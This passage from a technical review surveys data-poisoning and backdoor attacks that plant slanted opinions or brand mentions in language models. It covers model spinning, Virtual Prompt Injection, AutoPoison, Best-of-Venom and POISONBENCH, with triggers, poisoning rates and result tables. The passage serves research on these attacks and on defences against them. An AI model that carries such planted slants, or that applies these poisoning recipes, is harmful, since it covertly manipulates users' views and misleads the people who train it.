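The percentages depend heavily on the classifiers. The toxicity classifier labelled 31.3% of the clean model's summaries of BBC news as toxic, so "toxic" in this table can't have its usual meaning. A more serious problem is that the same classifier both trained the model and scored its summaries. The summaries may really have become more positive, or they may only have gained features that this classifier scores as positive.

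The published examples suggest that this training produces both effective and ineffective spin. One article reports that a lion has escaped from a South African national park, and mentions that a lion killed a tourist at another park the week before. The summary with negative spin adds that the escape came "a week after a woman was mauled by a lion". This slant is effective because it only emphasizes a fact from the article. The summary with positive spin says that "a badass lion has escaped", which probably wouldn't improve a reader's opinion of the subject.

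Other summaries contain invented details. In the July version, the spun model's summary of a story about the tyre maker Michelin gave the price of a takeover as "undisclosed" without the trigger and as £1.5 billion with it. In another example, the positive summary of an article about a former mining area in Scotland reported "a strong sense of optimism" on the banks of the Clyde, a river that doesn't come up in the article. This summary had a higher ROUGE-1 score (37.3) than the clean model's summary (32.1). A small change in ROUGE is therefore weak evidence that slanted summaries are still accurate.

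### Where the attack was weak

Many summaries of articles containing the trigger stayed negative. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say this is because the effect depends on where the trigger appears in the article, and because some news can't be summarised both coherently and positively.

The choice of trigger mattered too, for reasons that aren't clear. Fifteen were tested, from common names to made-up ones. With seven of them, including "Twitter", "Mozilla" and the invented "Mark De Man", 68% to 71% of summaries were positive. With another seven, including "United Nations" and "Minsky", only about 50% were. How common the name was doesn't explain the difference, since "Mozilla" and "Minsky" were both rare in the training articles. The first group lost 2.0 to 2.4 points of ROUGE-1 and the second less than 1, so training seems to have produced different compromises between slant and quality. The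 most important result for an attacker is that invented names can work, because the thing being promoted may not have existed when the model was first trained.

Training for 300,000 steps instead of the usual 200,000 improved summary quality but produced fewer positive summaries. With the trigger, ROUGE-1 returned to 41.8, but only 49% of the summaries were positive.

Results on other kinds of text varied widely. The share of positive summaries rose from 52.3% to 75.8% on short written dialogues, and from 42.7% to 54.3% on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The attack largely failed on Newsroom, a collection of about a million articles from 38 publishers. The share there rose only from 48.9% to 51.3%, while ROUGE-1 fell from 38.6 to 35.0, the largest loss on any of the five datasets. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe all these results as similar to the ones on BBC news, which isn't true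 of Newsroom, and they don't discuss why it was different. Too little training may be part of the reason, because 100,000 steps with four examples each would have covered less than half of the articles.

Spinning harmed translation most. Spinning a German-to-English model raised the share of outputs with the chosen sentiment from 31.2% to 53.6%, but lowered BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation, from 39.4 to 32.1. The texts were short, so a single changed word could alter the meaning, and the vocabularies matched poorly. The result also fits the idea that spinning needs a task with many acceptable outputs, since translation allows fewer than summarization.

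### GPT-2 and the trace it left

The shift was far larger in GPT-2, which has more freedom because it continues a text instead of summarising one. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained the 124-million-parameter version on news articles. With the trigger, the share of positive text rose from 48.3% to 94.4%.

They measured quality by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token of existing text. A perplexity of 26 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 26 equally likely tokens. With the trigger, perplexity rose from 26.3 to 29.4, which they call a slight drop in quality. But perplexity doesn't measure the text that the model writes, and the published samples are poor. Continuing the story about the escaped lion, the spun model praised "fantastic protection measures" and "this fantastic opportunity", and it used "fantastic" four times in its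 text about the Scottish mining area. A reader would notice something odd but might not suspect that anyone had planned it.

The attack also made GPT-2's text less positive when the trigger was absent. Without the trigger, 34.8% of the text was positive, compared with 48.3% for the clean model. In a repeat of the experiment with a different sentiment classifier, the share fell from 39.6% to 32.5%. The likely cause is the fourth term of the loss, which pushes all text without the trigger towards negative sentiment.

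A tester could see this trace without knowing the trigger. A gap of 13.5 points would show up clearly in a few hundred texts from each model, on any ordinary news topics. The detection test that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed instead looks for names that change a model's output unusually much. Comparing the models requires a clean version of the same model, which someone who downloads a modified model from a stranger may not have.

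The attack changed outputs without the trigger even more in a patent summariser. The clean model's summaries were positive 83.6% of the time, but without the trigger the spun model's were positive only 44.3% of the time. With the trigger, the share was 91.7%, about 8 points above the clean model, so the attack changed sentiment far less on the patents it targeted than on ordinary ones.

A careful attacker could probably avoid leaving this trace. The BBC summariser showed almost none at $c = 4$. The toxicity experiments omitted the fourth term because that classifier has no "non-toxic" label to push towards, and the slant still barely appeared in other summaries. Dropping the term might have worked for sentiment too, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov don't report testing this.

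### When models could write the examples themselves

Model spinning exists because slanted examples were hard to produce in 2021. By 2023, a capable language model could write them on request. Yan and colleagues instructed an OpenAI model to answer questions about Biden negatively, then kept only the answers. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* used GPT-3.5 Turbo in the same way to insert a brand into answers, and also tried a much smaller open model.

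Training on written answers is ordinary fine-tuning, so the attacker needs no pseudo-words, matching vocabularies or compensating terms. More importantly, the attacker no longer needs to control the training, and can put the finished examples into a dataset that someone else will use. The attacker can also better control how strong the slant is. A classifier's loss keeps falling as text becomes more positive, which may be why GPT-2 used "fantastic" so often. Yan and colleagues could instead instruct the writing model to make the shift subtle.

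Even attackers who control the training now tend to train the model on written answers. A dishonest model maker could use model spinning, but all five attacks that Das and colleagues compared use target answers. The most effective attack used answers from GPT-4. Its average negativity, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.37 or 0.48, depending on the format of the training answers. The other four used answers from the small Llama 2 model under attack and averaged between 0.17 and 0.29. The clean model scored 0.13. Das and colleagues suggest that the first attack worked better because GPT-4 is the better writer, but they didn't test this by giving all the attacks the same answers.

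Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov have also changed their approach. In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2024), written with Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, they made hidden changes to a picture so that an unmodified model would describe it with a slant, such as a political bias. They had ChatGPT write the slanted answers and adjusted the picture until the model reproduced them. They used a separate model only to check ChatGPT's answers, and had ChatGPT rewrite them if fewer than 80% had the intended slant.

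## Poisoned instruction data that ties an opinion to a topic

Virtual Prompt Injection plants an opinion through question-and-answer pairs that end up in a developer's instruction-tuning data.

### From a hidden instruction to a training set

The attacker first picks a topic and writes a hidden instruction about it. Yan and colleagues attacked three topics (Joe Biden, OpenAI and abortion), and their instruction asked for answers whose overall sentiment towards the topic was subtly more negative, where appropriate. They built the poisoned data as follows:

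1. They collected questions about the topic. ChatGPT wrote these, using the procedure that Alpaca's makers had used for their own data, with the added requirement that every question concern the topic.
2. They had a capable teacher model answer each question with the hidden instruction attached. The teacher was text-davinci-003, the OpenAI model that had also written Alpaca's ordinary training answers.
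3. They deleted the hidden instruction and kept only the question and the slanted answer.

If $t_i$ is a question, $p$ the hidden instruction, $M^*$ the teacher and $\oplus$ the joining of two texts, the poisoned set is

$$D = \{(t_i, r_i)\}, \qquad r_i = M^*(t_i \oplus p).$$

The instruction $p$ shaped every answer in this set but appears nowhere in it.

Someone who inspects the dataset finds sensible questions with fluent, relevant answers and no odd strings. But the rule isn't written anywhere in the data, so the model has to learn from examples both the slant and which questions it applies to.

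Yan and colleagues replaced 520 of Alpaca's 52,000 training examples, or 1%, with poisoned ones. They then tested the 7-billion-parameter model on 200 new questions per topic, leaving out any worded much like a training question so that the model couldn't do well by repeating memorised answers.

### How far the answers moved

The table gives the share of answers that ChatGPT, as the judge model, labelled negative towards the topic.

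| Model | Joe Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Alpaca | 0.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Alpaca trained on the same questions with ordinary answers | 0.5% | 4.0% | 8.5% |
| Clean Alpaca, openly told to be negative | 11.0% | 21.0% | 25.5% |
| Alpaca trained on random questions with slanted answers | 10.5% | 34.5% | 22.0% |
| Alpaca with Virtual Prompt Injection | 44.5% | 72.0% | 32.0% |
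| Teacher, openly told to be negative | 44.0% | 76.5% | 34.0% |

Training on ordinary answers about the topic hardly changed the model's opinion, so the effect comes from the slant in the poisoned answers.

More surprisingly, the poisoned model was more negative than a clean Alpaca that had the instruction in its prompt. Alpaca was a weak model and often failed to slant its answers when asked, but the poisoned version learned how from hundreds of finished examples in its training data.

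The fourth row uses the method of *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*. The teacher still wrote its answers under the hidden instruction, but the questions were drawn at random from Alpaca's data, so few of them related to Biden. Choosing questions about the topic made the attack about four times as effective on Biden and twice as effective on OpenAI. The gain on abortion was smaller, from 22% to 32%.

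The slant often takes the form of an added sentence or two. When asked what data OpenAI uses to train its models, the steered Alpaca listed books, articles and websites, as a clean model might, then added that such data is often limited and can make the models less accurate or reliable. On some questions, the clean model's answer is already just as negative. When asked whether OpenAI had been involved in anything controversial, the clean and steered models both gave answers that the judge scored at −3.

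Answer quality fell more on topics where the model's opinion shifted more. The average grade GPT-4 gave the answers fell by 2.6 points out of 10 for OpenAI, 2.0 for Biden and 1.0 for abortion.

### How few examples it takes

The attack works with far fewer than 520 poisoned examples. With 26 (0.05% of the data), the share of negative answers about Biden rose from zero to 26%, and with 52 it rose to about 40%. It reached 44.5% with 260 and was the same with 520.

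Yan and colleagues attribute this plateau to test questions that leave no room for criticism, and the teacher's results fit that explanation. Even when openly told to be negative, the teacher was negative about Biden only 44% of the time. The poisoned answers presumably had about the same mix, so more of them would only have taught the model the same thing.

The 26 poisoned examples were only 0.05% of the dataset, but they made up about four-fifths of its examples about Biden, because only seven of Alpaca's original examples mentioned him. The attack was therefore less efficient than the 0.05% rate suggests. Yan and colleagues also tested how honest data competes with the poison by keeping the number of poisoned examples at 260 and adding ordinary answers about Biden.

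| Ordinary Biden examples added | Slanted share of all Biden examples | Negative answers | Negative answers as a share of 44.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 44.5% | 100% |
| 130 | 65% | 29.0% | 65% |
| 260 | 49% | 21.5% | 48% |
| 390 | 40% | 14.5% | 33% |
| 520 | 33% | 13.0% | 29% |

The second and fourth columns are close throughout. In this experiment, how hostile the model's answers were depended mostly on the share of the Biden material that was slanted, and little on the size of the whole dataset. The number of poisoned examples must matter too, because 26 of them made up 79% of the Biden material but produced only 58% of the full effect.

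If the pattern holds for other topics, the easiest subjects to attack are those that a dataset barely covers, such as a new company or a local politician. A developer could protect a subject by adding balanced answers about it, but as Yan and colleagues point out, nobody can do this in advance for every subject an attacker might choose.

### Why abortion moved least

Negative steering shifted answers about OpenAI by 66 points but answers about abortion by only 22. Yan and colleagues guess that pretraining explains the difference. People have argued about abortion for decades, so a base model's training data includes a great deal of text about it. OpenAI was a fairly recent subject with less text written about it, so a few hundred examples could more easily override what the model had learned.

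This is plausible, but three topics are too few to establish it, and the teacher's results suggest a simpler explanation. When openly told to be negative, the teacher was also far less negative about abortion (34.0%) than about OpenAI (76.5%), so the poisoned answers about abortion were probably milder. If the teacher's rate is the most the attack could achieve, Alpaca made 94% of the possible shift on OpenAI and 92% on abortion, so abortion was hardly more resistant by this measure.

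Yan and colleagues repeated the attack with LoRA, a weaker form of training that uses less computing power because it freezes the model's own weights and trains a small set of added ones. The 7-billion-parameter model then made 79% of the possible shift on OpenAI but only 16% on abortion. This gives more support to the guess about strong prior associations, but the milder examples could also explain the gap, since a faint slant is harder to learn than an obvious one.

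Later results from Das and colleagues suggest that the wording of the training answers matters more than the topic. They ran the same attack on Llama 2, with GPT-4 as the teacher and a judge that scored negativity from 0 to 1. When each training answer contained only a slanted response, models scored 0.20 to 0.25 on abortion, well below their scores on Biden (0.39 to 0.45) and OpenAI (0.47 to 0.51). When each training answer gave an ordinary response followed by a slanted one, the abortion scores rose to between 0.46 and 0.52, level with the other two topics. Both versions started from the same base model, so its pretraining can't be the only reason the abortion scores were low in the first. Das and colleagues describe the effect of the longer format on this attack as negligible, which is true for OpenAI but not for abortion.

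### Larger and newer models

With full fine-tuning, Yan and colleagues found little difference between models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, although absorbing more from pretraining might have made the larger one harder to steer. The effect had probably already plateaued in both. LoRA made it practical to test larger models and left more room for the effect to grow.

| Model size | Joe Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
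|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 33.0% | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| 13 billion | 35.5% | 56.5% | 16.5% |
| 30 billion | 39.0% | 65.5% | 21.0% |
| 65 billion | 40.5% | 72.5% | 28.0% |

The clean models' rates changed by no more than four points between sizes on any topic. Some of the differences between sizes in the table are small enough to be sampling error, but the largest model was the most negative on all three topics.

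Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested how model size affects this kind of poisoning in 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They had Claude 3 write questions about Biden and answer them as a Fox News personality might, then put up to 100 of these pairs into training sets of 5,000 examples. Larger models generally picked up the hostility faster, though Google's Gemma 2 series seemed to show the opposite trend. The rest of the training data consisted of passages from books, with no ordinary answers to balance the slanted ones, so the attack was easier than it would be with a normal instruction dataset. Bowen and colleagues had an accidental scenario in mind, in which a company that wants a balanced news-editing model could end up with a slanted one because it chose its training articles carelessly.

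Other evidence on model size is mixed, but none of it suggests that making a model larger protects it. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) poisoned older models so that they mislabelled the sentiment of a text, and the rate of errors the attack caused more than doubled between 770 million and 3 billion parameters. In *PoisonForge* (2026), Sun, Suri and colleagues planted names in answers to particular tasks and found no consistent relationship between model size and the attack's success.

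Commercial models have been vulnerable too. Yan and colleagues poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and 29% of its answers about Biden were negative, compared with 0.5% for a clean model. When Bowen and colleagues used the same service in 2024, OpenAI's moderation system blocked the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, but GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o all learned a significant political bias.

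For *ToxScreen* (2026), Hughes and colleagues steered the most recent open models in these studies against Elon Musk. They had Claude write neutral questions about Musk and hostile answers to them. The questions fell into eight categories, including comparisons, requests for recommendations and questions that involve him only indirectly. To limit the hostility to Musk, they added 500 questions of the same kinds about other subjects, with neutral answers, and 500 ordinary Alpaca examples. Most of their models had a poisoning rate of 10%, or about 111 hostile examples if all 1,000 others were kept.

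The table shows the strongest Musk backdoor for each base model. For comparison, the last column gives the strongest result for a different attack, in which a token trigger or similar cue makes the model gloomy about any subject.

| Base model | Hostile answers about Musk | Gloomy answers with the other trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 95% | 83% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 63% | 85% |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 92% | 5% |
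| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 97% | 71% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 55% | 75% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 100% | 8% |

Newer models can be poisoned too, and size again explains little. The smallest model was almost as negative about Musk as the largest. Two models that hardly learned the general negativity still criticised Musk in over 90% of the answers that discussed him. The two attacks differ in both trigger and payload, so either or both could explain the different results.

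These rates are higher than the ones for Alpaca, but the steering is cruder. In one published example, a user asks about Tesla's factories and the model calls them "symbols of his erratic management style". Picking the strongest backdoor for each base model also makes the attack look stronger, especially with only 60 test questions. Hughes and colleagues trained clean controls, but their headline results don't include the controls' rate on the Musk questions. That rate is probably low, though some questions about Musk would draw criticism from any model.

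### When the maker plants the opinion

Das and colleagues studied the case where the attacker is the model's maker, who can use any poisoning rate or training method. They ran over 1,000 evaluations, mostly on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They used the same three topics and test questions as Yan and colleagues.

They compared five attacks. Three use a topic trigger: Virtual Prompt Injection with answers from GPT-4, ordinary fine-tuning on slanted answers that Llama 2 wrote itself, and DPO. The other two also need particular words in the question. The composite attack requires several chosen words to all appear, while EmbedX makes ordinary words act as triggers by adjusting the model's internal vectors for them. The table shows the average negativity of answers about Biden when the training answers contained only the slanted response. The clean model scored 0.13.

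| Poisoning rate | GPT-4's answers | Llama 2's own answers | DPO | Composite words | EmbedX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 33% | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

Das and colleagues conclude that topic triggers generally work better than token triggers for planting negative opinions. They suggest that a token trigger changes mainly the weights connected with a few words, while a topic trigger changes the model more broadly. They didn't test this explanation, and the evidence for their conclusion is thin. The most successful topic attack was also the only one that used answers from GPT-4. Ordinary fine-tuning on Llama 2's own answers averaged 0.21 across all topics and rates, the same as the composite attack and slightly below EmbedX.

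DPO averaged 0.29, but some of its models were badly damaged. The one that scored 0.61 got only 21% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam where guessing gives about 25% and the clean model got 46%. Two of the other three DPO models in the table also got below 25% on MMLU. The judge's instructions were to rate how negative a text was, with no target named, so a broken model could score high by writing unpleasant text about anything. Virtual Prompt Injection left the MMLU score unchanged, so its result is more convincing.

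The specific trigger can matter more than the type of trigger. Li and colleagues used 500 instructions from Alpaca's data to train models to insult the user whenever a fixed string appeared. The table gives the success rate with each trigger. Without the trigger, the rate was never above about 6%.

| Trigger | Llama 2, 7 billion | Llama 2, 13 billion | Llama 3, 8 billion | Mistral, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
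| "BadMagic" | 65% | 74% | 85% | 92% |
| "Discussing OpenAI" | 14% | 82% | 39% | 73% |
| "Current year: 2024" | 5% | 13% | 13% | 9% |
| All three together | 63% | 89% | 91% | 80% |
| One of the three, chosen at random | 19% | 28% | 15% | 12% |

Li and colleagues suggest that a year is too ordinary a string for a model to associate with a new behaviour. That can't be the full explanation, because the same string made the models refuse 45% to 93% of requests when refusal was the payload. A comparison of only one or two triggers of each type could therefore come out either way by chance. Das and colleagues guarded against this by averaging over twelve trigger words, but they used only three topics.

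Their other main finding is that higher poisoning rates generally make an attack stronger, contrary to earlier work. In the Biden results, only the composite attack grew steadily stronger as the rate rose. Virtual Prompt Injection was as strong at 5% as at 100%, which agrees with the plateau Yan and colleagues found. Fine-tuning on Llama 2's own answers had no effect at 50% but reached 0.44 at 100%. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 showed the same jump, so it's unlikely to be a fluke.

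At 100% the training set contains no ordinary examples to show the model how to behave on other subjects. The jump may have happened because the model became more negative in general. Das and colleagues tested the model only on questions about the attacked topic and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that doesn't measure tone. A maker who wanted to slant answers about a single politician would need to know whether answers about other politicians had changed too. Yan and colleagues checked this at 1%, but whether those answers change at 100% remains unknown.

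### Whether praise is harder to plant

Das and colleagues report that none of the five attacks made Llama 2 much more positive. The best scores were 0.10, only 0.03 below the clean model, and DPO often made answers more negative. Their two possible explanations are that the clean model was already positive and had little room to improve, as Yan and colleagues had also proposed, and that positive answers are harder for a model to learn.

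To support the second explanation, they measured how well the clean Llama 2 predicted the training answers. Its perplexity was higher on the positive answers for every topic: 7.2 against 5.4 for Biden, 7.5 against 6.0 for OpenAI, and 6.1 against 5.6 for abortion. They also calculated a likelihood margin,

$$\log \pi(y^- \mid x) - \log \pi(y^+ \mid x),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to an answer, and $y^-$ and $y^+$ are the negative and positive answers to the same question $x$. The average margin was above zero for all three topics, so the model found the negative answers more probable. Das and colleagues argue that a small amount of fine-tuning is unlikely to reverse this preference, and that negative steering therefore has a head start.

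The margin is weaker evidence than the perplexity because it sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Each extra token lowers the total, so the positive answers could look less probable just because they were longer. Perplexities between 5 and 8 must be averages per token, which makes them less sensitive to length.

But neither number compares praise with the model's ordinary answer, which is the comparison that matters. A model that has learned to praise Biden must be more likely to produce praise than its ordinary answer, and whether it is also more likely to produce praise than a hostile answer hardly matters. The two explanations are also hard to reconcile. If Llama 2 leaned towards hostile text about these topics, its ordinary answers shouldn't have scored as low as 0.13. The positive answers may have been harder to predict for some other reason, such as an unusually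 effusive style.

A more basic problem is that the judge could barely detect praise. Its scale ran from no negativity to extreme negativity, and "no negativity" covered both neutral and supportive answers. A model that went from a dry summary of Biden's policies to open admiration might have scored about the same before and after. Removing all criticism could have lowered the score by only 0.13, while a negative attack could have raised it by up to 0.87. This ceiling effect would make positive steering look weak however well it worked.

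Yan and colleagues' results on Alpaca are a better test because their scale measures shifts in both directions. On abortion, where the clean model's answers had plenty of room to become more positive, positive steering gained 37.5 points and negative steering only 22, so a model can learn to be more favourable.

Taking the teacher's rate as the limit, praise achieved a smaller share of the possible shift than criticism did on abortion (78% against 92%) and a much smaller share on Biden (68% against 101%), where few answers were left to turn positive. On OpenAI, praise achieved a slightly larger share (97% against 94%). Praise may be slightly harder to plant, but most of the apparent difficulty arises because fewer answers could be turned positive. Rescoring the Llama 2 answers on a two-sided scale would be an easy way to check this.

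## Poisoned examples and ratings that insert brands and web addresses

An advertiser may only need a model to mention a product more often, even if the model's opinion of it doesn't change. In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, Manli Shu and colleagues planted brand names with a method they call AutoPoison.

### A brand name in answers to any question

AutoPoison builds its poisoned examples the same way as Virtual Prompt Injection, except that the hidden instruction is to mention a chosen name, such as "McDonald's". The questions come from an existing instruction dataset and can be about anything, so the model learns no trigger condition and the payload is active whatever the question is.

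Shu and colleagues tested this in 2023 on OPT, a family of open models from 2022, using versions with 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Their training set had 52,000 questions with answers from GPT-4, and they replaced between 1% and 10% of the answers. They then tested the models on about 15,000 human-written questions from a different dataset and counted how many answers contained the name at least once.

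The brand appeared more often at higher poisoning rates and in the answers of larger OPT models. Shu and colleagues link the effect of model size to the larger models' better generalisation. A cruder attack, which pasted "at McDonald's" into existing answers at random points, had less effect and made the training answers less fluent.

The effect also varied among models of about the same size, 7 billion parameters. At poisoning rates up to 5%, Llama and OPT named McDonald's about equally often, while Llama 2 named it less often. Llama 2 was the newest of the three, but three models are too few to tell whether its age, its training data or something else made the difference.

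The attack planted mentions of the brand, but not always favorable ones. When asked for an unpopular opinion, one poisoned model answered that McDonald's is a terrible fast food chain. When asked for Sweden's most famous companies, it listed McDonald's first, ahead of Ikea and Volvo. Standard measures of text quality barely changed. At a 10% poisoning rate, the perplexity of the largest model's answers rose only from 2.55 to 2.78, because a false statement can still be fluent. Shu and colleagues say users would find it hard to tell that the model was corrupted. That seems right for an answer that suggests a McDonald's-themed dinner party, but less so for the list of Swedish companies.

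They also tried a plausible restaurant name ("Ristorante Pecorino"), an invented brand ("Snake Emporium") and a link to a YouTube video. All of them worked, and the invented brand had the strongest effect. This may be because a name without an established meaning fits into more answers than the name of a burger chain does, but that is only a guess, since they tested just one name of each type.

The link is a harder test because the model has to reproduce every character. A 1.3-billion-parameter model did so, and it also described the link to suit the question. It offered the same address as a guide to what was on the ballot in Wisconsin, as help with planning a first date and as a recipe for Chantilly cream. In another answer it attached the link to the title of a Rihanna album. The descriptions were plausible but false, since the address leads to Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up".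 Such descriptions would help an attacker who wanted traffic, because they give readers a reason to click.

Later researchers have made brand insertion appear only after someone compresses the model, and have passed it from teacher to student by distillation.

### How ratings become a reward

An attacker can also promote a brand through preference ratings. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) did this by adding pairs of answers in which the one marked better mentions a chosen target.

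In RLHF, a reward model $r_\theta$ gives a score to an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Let $y^p$ be the preferred answer in a pair and $y^r$ the rejected one. The reward model's estimate of the probability that a rater would choose $y^p$ is $\sigma(r_\theta(x,y^p) - r_\theta(x,y^r))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^p) - r_\theta(x,y^r)\big)\big].$$

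If both answers get the same score, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. The pairs that the reward model currently ranks wrongly influence training the most.

Now suppose an attacker adds a thousand pairs whose preferred answers praise Coca-Cola. A reward model trained without these pairs will rank many of them wrongly, so their loss is high. The pairs cover all sorts of questions, but giving a bonus for praising Coca-Cola lowers the loss on all of them. Very few honest pairs mention Coca-Cola, so little in the data counteracts the bonus.

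Rewarding every mention of Coca-Cola would also reward criticism of it. Baumgärtner and colleagues therefore added pairs of answers that ranked criticism below both praise and ordinary answers. These pairs raised the share of comparisons in which an ordinary good answer outscored a mention with the wrong sentiment from 0.6% to 79%. An attacker who only wants mentions can leave these pairs out.

In 95% of comparisons after the full attack, the reward model scored answers praising the target above the answers that human raters had preferred, up from 31% with the clean reward model. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72%, so a developer who checked only those would see nothing wrong.

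But the bonus also applied to praise for a competitor, so an attack meant to promote Coca-Cola would also promote Pepsi. When the researchers replaced Coca-Cola with Pepsi in the praising answers, they still beat the raters' choices 86% of the time, compared with 97% for Coca-Cola.

### How three rounds of selection spread the brand

The reward model affects users only through the language model it helps train. Baumgärtner and colleagues did this training with a method called best-of-N. The language model generated 32 answers to each training prompt, the reward model scored them, and the language model was trained on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. They repeated this three times.

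Selection can make a rare behaviour common very quickly. If a share $p$ of the answers mention the target, and the reward model always picks a mention when there is one, the share of mentions in the next training set is

$$1-(1-p)^{32}.$$

A starting share of 1% becomes 28% after one round and almost 100% after two. Real reward models are less consistent, but the principle is the same.

The experiment used the "helpful" part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset of rated conversations from Anthropic. Baumgärtner and colleagues added 2,000 poisoned pairs to about 44,000 clean ones. They also put 1,000 of the poisoned answers into the data for the initial fine-tuning, so the language model had already been trained on examples of the payload before the selection began. The language model was FLAN-T5 with 11 billion parameters, already an older design in 2024.

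The table gives the percentage of test prompts for which the top-ranked answer mentioned the target with the intended sentiment.

| Target and sentiment | After fine-tuning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coca-Cola, praise | 7.9 | 55.5 | 97.4 | 99.9 |
| Coca-Cola, criticism | 0.8 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 11.2 |
| Pfizer, praise | 11.6 | 72.6 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Pfizer, criticism | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
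| Planned Parenthood, praise | 12.1 | 67.4 | 98.9 | 99.5 |
| Planned Parenthood, criticism | 2.4 | 10.9 | 43.2 | 75.2 |

These rates are for the best-scoring answer out of several. A user who got a single unranked answer would probably see the target less often, at least in the early rounds.

By the third round, the model praised Coca-Cola in reply to almost every prompt. A developer who read a few answers would not release it. Baumgärtner and colleagues acknowledge that the attack can be "over-aggressive" and suggest that an attacker might want mentions only for certain prompts.

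### Why hostile mentions lagged behind

Baumgärtner and colleagues tested six targets on two datasets. They counted an attack as successful if the rate of planted praise or criticism kept rising and reached at least 10% after three rounds. Eleven of the 12 attempts to plant praise succeeded, compared with seven of the 12 attempts to plant criticism. Praise for Coca-Cola reached nearly 100%, while criticism of Pfizer stayed below 1%. The choice of company doesn't explain this gap, because praise for Pfizer did just as well as praise for Coca-Cola.

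Errors by the judge model can't explain the Pfizer result either. The judge may have missed some hostile answers, since its labels on this dataset matched human ones less often for the criticism attacks (80%) than for the praise attacks (93%). But only 0.8% of answers mentioned Pfizer at all after the third round of the criticism attack.

Part of the explanation is that the reward model had learned to favour criticism less strongly than praise. Answers criticising Pfizer beat the raters' choices in 77% of comparisons, against 94% for answers praising it. Selection greatly widens this gap, because an answer has to beat 31 others to enter the next training set. If the comparisons were independent, an answer with a 94% chance in each would win them all about 15% of the time, and one with a 77% chance about 0.03% of the time. They aren't independent, so the true figures must be different.

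Criticism probably started at a disadvantage because HH-RLHF's raters were choosing the more helpful answer. An unprompted attack on a drug company rarely helps, while a friendly aside may do little harm. Even the clean reward model scored the praising version of an answer above the critical version 64% of the time.

This can't be the full explanation, because praise also did better on the other dataset, a set of questions and answers from Reddit, where the clean reward model slightly favoured the critical versions. After fine-tuning alone, however, praise appeared about three times as often as criticism on average, so the language model itself may have been more likely to produce it.

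The Reddit data also shows that a strongly biased reward isn't enough. Praise for Coca-Cola rose only from 3.2% to 6.1%, even though the poisoned reward model favoured it in 94% of comparisons. The reward model can only select mentions that the language model writes. Every attack that started above 5.3% succeeded, and Baumgärtner and colleagues infer that an attacker who could poison only the ratings would need a target that the clean model already mentions fairly often. They didn't test this, but when they used a clean reward model to rank the poisoned language model's answers, it chose few mentions until most of the answers contained one. Using separate sources for the fine-tuning data and the ratings should therefore weaken the attack.

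In the experiments on Biden, praise seemed harder to insert than criticism, but the clean model's answers about him were usually positive already, which left less room for an increase. A clean model's answers about wrinkles don't mention Coca-Cola, so praise and criticism of the brand both start near zero.

### Poisoned ratings without a reward model

Many developers now use DPO, which trains the chatbot directly on the pairs. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *POISONBENCH*, used it to compare 22 open models, most of them from 2023 and 2024. The DPO loss has the same shape as the reward model's:

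$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^p|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^p|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^r|x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the chatbot gives an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability it gave before this training began, and $\beta$ sets how strongly a change in probability counts. An answer's "reward" is how much more probable the answer has become.

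Fu and colleagues poisoned 3% of HH-RLHF by inserting one of four targets into the preferred answers: Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration. In one example, an answer about travelling from New York to California asks whether the user will be driving a Tesla. They left the fine-tuning data clean. Unlike the earlier attacks in this section, their attack used a token trigger, a short everyday question at the end of the prompt.

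The table shows, for nine of the models, how many percentage points more often the target appeared with the trigger than in a clean model's answers.

| Model | Tesla | Starbucks | Trump | Immigration | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5, 9 billion | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Phi-2 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 8.8 | 3.6 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 4.3 | 94.9 | 95.9 | 72.4 | 66.9 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 11.1 | 25.2 | 2.1 | 9.5 | 12.0 |
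| Llama 3, 8 billion | 5.6 | 14.3 | 86.1 | 64.1 | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 3.8 | 77.7 | 1.7 | 40.9 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 77.4 | 72.1 | 83.7 | 79.9 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 66.5 | 54.4 | 76.8 | 18.5 | 54.0 |
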